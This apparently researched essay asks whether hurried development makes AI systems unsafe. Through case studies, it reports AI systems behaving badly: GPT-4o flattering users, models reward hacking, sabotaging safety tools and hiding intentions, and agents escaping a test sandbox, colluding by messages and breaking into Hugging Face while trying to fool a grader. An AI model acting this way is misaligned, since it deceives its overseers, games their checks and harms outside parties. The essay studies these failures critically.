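The audience affects a system more directly when users' approval is part of its training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

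OpenAI updates such a model by first training it on examples of ideal answers (quoted in Willison, 2025) and then using reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It later concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

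A thumbs-up records what somebody thinks of an answer soon after reading it. If the answer encourages them to send an angry email to their employer, they may give it a thumbs-up that evening and regret sending the email the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

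Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so it had no score to set against the favourable results. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The complaint about the original GPT-4o in 2024 was that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, but this time testers noticed something and OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight.

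The failure fits Bostrom's account only in part. OpenAI chose a signal that was cheap to collect, and the signal favoured answers that made a good impression. But nothing in its explanation suggests that OpenAI was indifferent to how the model behaved. Honesty was already among the principles in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. Having a good goal in writing did not prevent the failure, because part of the training rewarded something else. (Reward hacking can have the same cause when a program does the scoring.)

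OpenAI published a good deal about its mistake, so the case is unusually well documented. But its account of the cause is a company's judgement of its own work. It did not publish an experiment that trained the same model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### When demonstrations make systems safer

Showing a system to people can also reveal its faults. Users of the new GPT-4o quickly noticed the flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI might have taken longer to find it if it had kept the model to itself. One of Uber's demonstrations made a BuzzFeed reporter carsick, according to Business Insider. That was a real fault, and the reporter's discomfort gave Uber a reason to fix it.

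A demonstration can also test a rare, dangerous case. When it tests whether a car brakes for pedestrians, a carmaker that wants to impress the audience has to build a car that does. After the Tempe crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated it on a closed course, using a standard Volvo XC90 and a motorised dummy that crossed the road with a bicycle. The NTSB reported that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, had tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of safety equipment. Travelling at up to 37 mph, the S90 avoided an adult crossing in front of it.

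Staging the dangerous case also saves a lot of time. A tester would need about 150,000 ordinary trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the less sensitive delivery robot hit somebody. If a dummy were put in front of it on every trip, 29 trips would be enough. The tester would also have to count unnecessary stops, because otherwise a robot that never moved would pass.

Developers will tune for a staged test as well. If they know the dummy is always the same height and always crosses at walking pace, they may build a system that recognises that dummy and little else. An examiner can make this harder by changing the dummy, the lighting and the place without telling the developers. The more the cases vary, the more likely it is that making the system recognise people is the easiest way to pass.

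The need to impress probably makes a system safer when someone other than the developer chooses the test cases, includes dangerous ones, and can recognise a bad result. It probably makes the system less safe when the developer chooses the cases, especially if the harm is rare or slow to appear and preventing it makes the system look worse. By this standard, Uber's planned ride would have been a poor test, because few passengers on a smooth trip would wonder how the car would respond to someone crossing in the dark.

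Letting outsiders choose the test cases is not enough if they can't judge the results. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own questions, but they vote right after reading the answers. To find out whether a model's encouragement helped people, a tester would have to ask the same people weeks later what they had done with its advice.

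## How do hurried goals get into the training of current models?

In most training, a model makes many attempts at many tasks, and developers want a score soon after each attempt. Asking people weeks later what they did with the model's advice would be far too slow, so developers use a grader, which is a program or another model that decides whether the attempt counts as a success. Bostrom's programmer installs one final goal, whereas the developers of a current language model write thousands of small ones. The model learns from all of them, including any mistaken ones.

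### From task to training

Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI in 2026, drew on interviews with 18 people who build or use these tasks. They describe a training environment as the actions a model can take and everything that determines their effects. The environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website, a spreadsheet program or the code of a software project. A task adds an instruction and a grader. For example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on the rental site for certain dates, and the grader would check its answer. If the task is to fix a bug in the software project, the grader would run a set of tests.

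The model then practises by reinforcement learning, trying each task many times. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, an attempt with score *r* gets the weight

(*r* − *m*) / *d*,

where *m* is the average score of all the attempts at that task and *d* is their standard deviation. A positive weight makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task.

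Suppose a model tries a task 64 times, and the grader gives 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure. If half the attempts succeed honestly, the average *m* and the standard deviation *d* are both 0.5, and each success has a weight of +1. Now suppose another task is impossible because a file is missing. The model fails honestly in 63 attempts, but in the other it finds the answer key and copies it, and the grader accepts the copy. Then *m* is 1/64 and *d* is about 0.12, so the copied answer has a weight of +7.9 and each honest failure a weight of −0.13. The algorithm pushes the model towards the copied answer about eight times as hard as towards any single success on the ordinary task.

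When a task is impossible and its grader is lax, the task rewards only cheating. If no attempt had fooled the grader, the impossible task would only have wasted some computing. A lax grader does less damage on an easy task, because honest attempts also succeed and cheating gains little over them.

It can also defeat a simple check. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a model to solve a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task that no model solves may be impossible. The task with the missing file would meet the rule of one success in 64 because of the copied answer. A founder of one company mentioned a better check for tasks with no successes, which is to have a second person solve the task without help, but that takes an expert's time.

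### The price of checking

Specialised start-ups, older data suppliers and the AI companies' own staff build training environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. They also said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of work, and that the main obstacle to growth is maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Experts to write tasks are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to manage them and to make sure they have really checked their work and not just had a language model do it. One researcher complained that "what everyone does" is get an AI to write a buggy copy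 of a website, which is useless for training.

A company might still save money by checking less. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Suppose a careful check by a second expert costs $500 per task (an invented figure). Each bad task it catches saves $2,400, so checking saves money only if more than about 21% of the tasks are bad. A company that expected 10% of its tasks to be bad would skip the check, unless it also counted the harm from what the model learns from them. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one side of the choice is much easier to measure. The company can read the number of tasks off an invoice, but it may take months to notice that the model has learned to cheat.

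In Barber and Denain's interviews, buyers named reward hacking as their top concern, so the interviews don't suggest that developers are indifferent to it. The article also reports that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. However, many of the people interviewed sell environments and have a reason to stress quality, and the article doesn't name any of them, so they can't be held to their claims.

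### What a model learns by cheating

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI models. A later comparison suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. Researchers gave identical tasks to two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning than V3, cheated substantially more often. When researchers closed loopholes in the test environments, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the models solved as many tasks correctly as before. Developers can therefore close at least some loopholes without making a system less capable, but they have to find them first.

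In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat at programming tasks affects a model's other behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that Anthropic had used these environments in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

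Strict prompts against hacking made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, according to a headline in The Decoder. A prompt that forbids cheating doesn't stop the grader from rewarding it, so a model trained on both learns that breaking rules is rewarded. Anthropic addressed this with inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but it behaved less harmfully in other ways, perhaps because cheating no longer involved disobeying anyone.

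Changing a sentence in a prompt takes far less work than repairing hundreds of graders, so developers might be tempted to do that instead. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions against this sort of broad misbehaviour can hide it, so that it reappears only when something in the context triggers it. A company that tested a model without the trigger would then believe the problem was gone.

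The 2025 study gave the model hints, so it can't show how often a model would learn to cheat in ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic have since trained a large model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted the training run to plausibly resemble one at a company that had put little effort into preventing reward hacking. In simulated tests, the trained model attacked outside computers to steal an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. The model never did this before the extra training.

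This comes closest to an experiment on neglect in a current model, because the researchers deliberately left in faults that a careful company would try to remove. The model seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader, so a company that relied on such tests might have missed the problem and released the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents got out of their isolated environment, messaged each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A smaller number ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

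In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and traced part of it back to training. On May 8, for example, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but had no internet access. It worked at the task for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get online. Four days later, an agent on a similar task was missing a database file and left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

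Other tasks rewarded agents for breaking through limits. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no control for setting it. It took over more of the computer than the task allowed, changed the record, and was also rewarded. In both cases, the graders scored only the result, not whether the agent had permission for what it did.

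When OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Probing of computer systems outside the task also increased in one of those runs. Total unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in one run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

OpenAI attributed the broken tasks to unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations, and said that the scale of its training made it hard to ensure that every task could be solved as intended. It said that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models and that it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had seen. It also found it hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts, because most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's history, and developers often want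 an agent to find a shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would attribute part of this to difficulty rather than neglect. But the agent that took over a computer to change a date went well beyond an ambiguous shortcut.

### When giving up scores nothing

OpenAI values persistence because complex tasks take a long time. It trained the research model to be persistent, and in the ExploitGym tests it let some agents work far longer than its products allow. The longer the agents could work, the more likely they were to look for a way out and join the exchange of messages.

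In OpenAI's own evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

The reason may be how graders score an agent that stops. Suppose a task is impossible, and an agent can either report this or look for a way round it. If the report scores 0, trying to fool the grader scores better on average, even with a 1% chance of success. The developer could give the report 0.2 points out of 1, but the agent would then do better by giving up on every task it had less than a 20% chance of solving. To prevent this, the developer would have to give those points only for impossible tasks, but a developer who knew which tasks were impossible would probably have fixed them.

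Penalizing an agent for going outside the task avoids this problem, but it takes more work than running tests on the final answer. It requires a usable definition of what counts as outside the task, and a grader that examines how the agent worked as well as what it produced.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were communicating through an internal service. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

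On July 4, the agents' activity crashed that service. The next day, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, set up a new copy, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on July 20, after another alert.

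OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the messages between agents were, and acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. These were failures of containment, and would have been even if every grader had been perfect. Restarting the tests two days after the discovery looks hurried, but OpenAI did not explain how it chose the date. Its staff had repaired the faults they knew about and may have thought that was enough.

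### METR's account

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack.

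Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that impossible tasks had pushed the agents into looking for ways to cheat. They cited an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved by the permitted method, which is to exploit one particular flaw. OpenAI's models had solved all but 22% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, the models had found accepted answers to at least 70 tasks that the permitted method could not solve. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and said they would fail otherwise, but OpenAI had not set up its grader to check, which would explain why it accepted these answers.

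The agents did not know that. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent much of the next few days looking for a way to fool this imaginary check.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. The disagreement affects how to prevent a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would discourage agents trying to steal them but not agents trying to fool the grader. On METR's account, a real check of the agents' methods might have led to much the same attack, because the agents already believed their methods were being checked.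 The missing check was a fault in the test, but it probably did not cause the break-in.

METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, so OpenAI's explanation rests on its own review. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They reported that it made errors, some of which they were slow to catch.

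### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during security tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic noted in its assessment that none of the instructions specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. This differs from the case of OpenAI's agents, which broke a written rule.

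In the incident that worried Anthropic most, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training environments were not directly rewarding it. It became less common when Anthropic added more environments that train for good behaviour.

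So the training environments may have failed to teach caution rather than rewarded recklessness. That is still a gap in the specification, but a different fault from a grader that rewards cheating. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### Was haste the cause?

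OpenAI documented impossible tasks, graders that accepted false success, and rewards for acting without permission. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said that a deadline had caused its training problems. OpenAI blamed unreliable infrastructure and scale, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured connection, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed described a shortage of good supervision. A company has some reason to attribute its own failure to misconfiguration rather than hurry, which justifies suspicion but isn't evidence of haste.

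Companies have some choice about scale, though. Suppose a company's experts can properly check 1,000 new tasks a month, but the company trains on 5,000. Four out of five tasks then go unchecked, even if every expert is conscientious and nobody mentions a deadline. The company could have used fewer tasks or waited. If it went ahead because a rival was doing the same, the result would resemble the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, with the unchecked tasks corresponding to the neglected safety work.

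More time would not have exposed every fault. Some loopholes become visible only when a model is capable enough to find them, and OpenAI found much of the cheating by rechecking old training runs with newer methods. A slower company using the older methods might have missed the same cases.

METR has called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. To establish whether haste was involved, investigators would also need to learn who knew about each fault, and when. If an engineer had reported the impossible spreadsheet task and a manager had kept it in to avoid delaying the run, that would be the choice Bostrom described. If nobody had noticed the task among all the others, the problem would have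 come from an earlier decision about how many tasks to use and how many people to hire to check them.

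## What happens at AI companies when safety work meets a release date?

Current and former staff of AI companies have described several disputes over safety work and release dates. Nearly all are about how long testers had with a finished model, or how well the company contained a model during its tests. Bostrom wrote about the goal a developer gives a system, but the staff hardly mention developers rushing to write that goal.

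Most of the accounts come from OpenAI.

### Bing and the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in a 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down, and he gave Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as an example.

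Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely. Bing Chat opened to the public in February 2023.

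Microsoft disputed this at the time. Its spokesman said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Kokotajlo's story was second-hand but has some support. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to that article, OpenAI's directors found that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not been forthcoming with them about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. The breach may or may not have been the test in India.

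If Kokotajlo was right, the companies neglected testing, since ordinary users used the model before the reviewers did. But nobody in the story mentions a deadline, so the story is weak evidence that haste was the reason.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before safety testing began. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new procedure for checking whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching someone to build a biological weapon. Three people told the Washington Post, whose report appeared in the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests. The testers completed them in one week, despite complaints from employees.

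A member of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, gave a milder account. He thought a week had been enough for the tests, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

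The fallback plan was a good idea, because after a bad result OpenAI would have lost an improved model and not the whole launch. But it could work only if a week was long enough to find something alarming and understand it. The team had already warned its advisers that they would have little time to read the results.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the people in the report claimed that the tests had missed a dangerous ability. The testing was neglected, but no resulting harm came to light. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* offered two explanations for the rush. OpenAI's managers may have accepted risks to the public for commercial success, or they may have thought that fears about current AI were exaggerated. If they held the second view and were right, a week was arguably enough, but the tests were supposed to establish whether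 they were right.

### From six months to a few days

A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. The company used to allow months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

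According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers had up to six months with GPT-4 but possibly less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Someone involved in testing o3 complained that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. This person said demand made the company want to release its models faster, and called the hurry reckless.

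OpenAI answered that it had automated some of the tests. This answer has some merit, because automation can shorten testing without reducing the number of tests. If 20 people spent 26 weeks putting a fixed list of questions to a model, that would be 520 person-weeks of work, but software might get through the same list in an afternoon.

But some safety testing is a search, in which each result suggests what to try next. In a hypothetical case where a tester needs two days to interpret a result and design the next test, six months allows about 90 rounds and a week allows three. One source for the Financial Times report said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only two months into the work. Automation can repeat a test that has already caught a problem, but it doesn't help much in finding problems nobody has thought to look for.

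### An email about monitoring

The closest match to Bostrom's account comes from OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

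In this case, someone raised a specific weakness, and a manager cited the release date as the reason for carrying on. The journalists had also seen messages from the time, so their account depends less on memory than most of the others. However, OpenAI neglected containment, since the employees complained about how the company monitored its models during tests.

It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's staff misjudged the early signs they did see, and they might have misjudged additional warnings too. But if the company had taken the emails seriously, it might have treated those early signs differently.

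According to the full report, which DT Next carried, employees had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly. The report also describes how, in July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let them read staff's internal messages. OpenAI's head of information security first told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

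OpenAI's spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The New York Times discloses in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its wording with care. In its answer, though, OpenAI did not dispute that the emails existed.

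### What people said when they left

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his public criticism of the company's priorities. Leike had helped lead a team working on how to control far more capable future systems. According to later press reports, the team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised. So part of the problem seems to have been a lack of resources, which a later release date would not have solved.

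William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI a few months before Leike, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a new product's shipping date.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, and oversaw them for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. He said its method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him.

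Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails once in 100 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a million uses. A company that starts with one safeguard and adds the others after something has gone wrong begins with a failure in every 100. (Real safeguards are rarely independent, and a tight deadline could weaken all three at once.)

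Robinson blamed confidence more than indifference. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him describing a culture of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and are optimistic that they can solve problems as they arise. This differs from Bostrom's explanation. A manager who expects to fix any fault later may care a great deal about safety and still have little reason to delay a launch to look for faults.

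According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the weeks before he resigned.

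The closest thing to a public dispute over what a product should do, rather than how long to test it, came in February 2026. According to KFGO, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed its plan to offer AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Even if she was dismissed for opposing the plan, the dispute was about whether to sell the product at all, so a later launch would not have settled it.

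### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to build a company that put safety first, but it too has had internal critics. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). He didn't name a launch or a test, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving.

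In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he criticised both companies' safety practices. His warning was about the speed of the whole industry, so it is more relevant to the race between companies than to any particular test.

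Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, though the companies had not released the models at the time of the report.

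The same people described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for whoever is checking. If this is correct, testers can't take a model's explanations at face value, so they learn less in the same amount of time than they used to. A company that kept its timetable unchanged would then be testing less thoroughly than before.

Much less is publicly known about Google, Meta and xAI. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind signed a 2024 open letter, organised mainly by people from OpenAI, that asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. Google and Meta have both disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside computers. Like OpenAI's, these were containment failures, but without testimony from the people who ran the tests, it is impossible to tell whether anyone was rushing. The only public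 evidence from xAI is a few departures in early 2026, which Entrepreneur described as part of a wave of warnings about safety and speed.

### What the companies held back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up time and products for the sake of safety.

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | The Hugging Face break-in |
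| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its own models' attacks on outside systems |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | A model got past new safeguards and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns that its own researchers raised |
| Reported in November | Anthropic | The start of training for a recent model | A need for more time to work on security |

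These costly decisions suggest that AI companies don't always put the release date first. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra over the summer while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

However, three of the five followed an incident, which is the pattern Robinson complained about. Some experts thought even the first pause came late. They told Fortune (2026), which published their view on July 25, that the models behind the break-in may have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt in development.

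GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to Bostrom's claim. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but held it back and accepted the loss after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. A developer who only wanted a system that worked and looked intelligent would have released it anyway.

Withholding the successor hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks earlier, and still had a new flagship model to sell. The fallback plan for GPT-4o would have limited the loss in much the same way. A company can act on a bad test result more easily when it has another product to offer. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny that month, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend. The decision was still real, but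 a company with no substitute product and no outside scrutiny might choose differently.

Whether Anthropic has slowed down depends on what its current speed is compared with. On the day the company's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems. He compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles per hour, could now go 200, and chooses to go 90 while working out how to do so safely. By that comparison, Anthropic is moving at less than half its possible speed but 50% faster than before. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

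Whether 90 is slow enough depends on how quickly safety work speeds up. Testing may keep pace if AI helps testers as much as it helps developers, but if it helps testers less, testing falls further behind with each model, even at a company that is holding itself back.

### How far to trust the accounts

The companies' own admissions are probably the best evidence, because the companies had good reason to stay silent. An OpenAI tester called the GPT-4o schedule squeezed and said it was not the best way to do it. The emails about monitoring are nearly as good. Kokotajlo's story about Bing is weaker because he heard it from others, and the fears staff expressed in November are weaker still as evidence of what executives have done.

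Anonymity makes it hard to know whether a source saw the decision or only heard complaints about it. But many of these critics had little to gain. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares back. At Anthropic, about 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares between them, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, a repost of an NPR report. That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though the distribution is surely uneven. An employee with that much at stake who tells a reporter that the company's models are unsafe is unlikely to be doing it for money. The money at stake makes the critics more likely to be sincere, though not necessarily right, and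 gives their colleagues a good reason to keep quiet.

People who leave differ from those who stay. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes a New Yorker profile in which Altman said that his "vibes" don't really fit with much traditional AI safety work. If so, some departures reflect a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and the people who left would have found almost any schedule too short. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would interpret the 2024 letter according to what they already thought about the AI safety movement.

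A few of the reports are disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Moving people between teams may or may not weaken the testing, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had.

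There is also no comparison group. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, but the accounts of shortened testing concern two models, GPT-4o and o3, which could be the worst cases or ordinary ones. A fair comparison would also need launches without a fixed date, to see whether testers still felt short of time, as people in many jobs do.

OpenAI probably looks worse than it should next to its rivals, because more is known about what happens there. It has many outspoken former employees, and it published a long technical report on its worst incident. If two companies rush the same number of launches, but journalists hear about half of them at one and a tenth at the other, the first will appear five times as careless. Kokotajlo, who has criticised OpenAI for years, thought it had unusually bad security and sloppy training practices, but added that the other AI companies were not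 much better.

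## Will customers and later repairs correct the neglect?

A developer's neglect does little harm if customers refuse to buy the resulting system, or if engineers repair it before anyone gets hurt. Several of Bostrom's critics expect one or the other. If they are right, the third and fourth steps of his argument fail.

### "We wouldn't buy one"

In 2020, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, hosted a dialogue between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Pinker considered avoiding idiotic behaviour part of what it means for an AI to work. He imagined a phone that whined and disobeyed its owner as its battery ran down, and said, "We wouldn't buy one." He also pointed out that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible. Carmakers also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic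 converter.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker called the paperclip story and others like it self-refuting. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without a test, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a request. Pinker argued that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install that ability. On this view, Bostrom's programmer can't take a shortcut, because a system that ignores what people want doesn't work.

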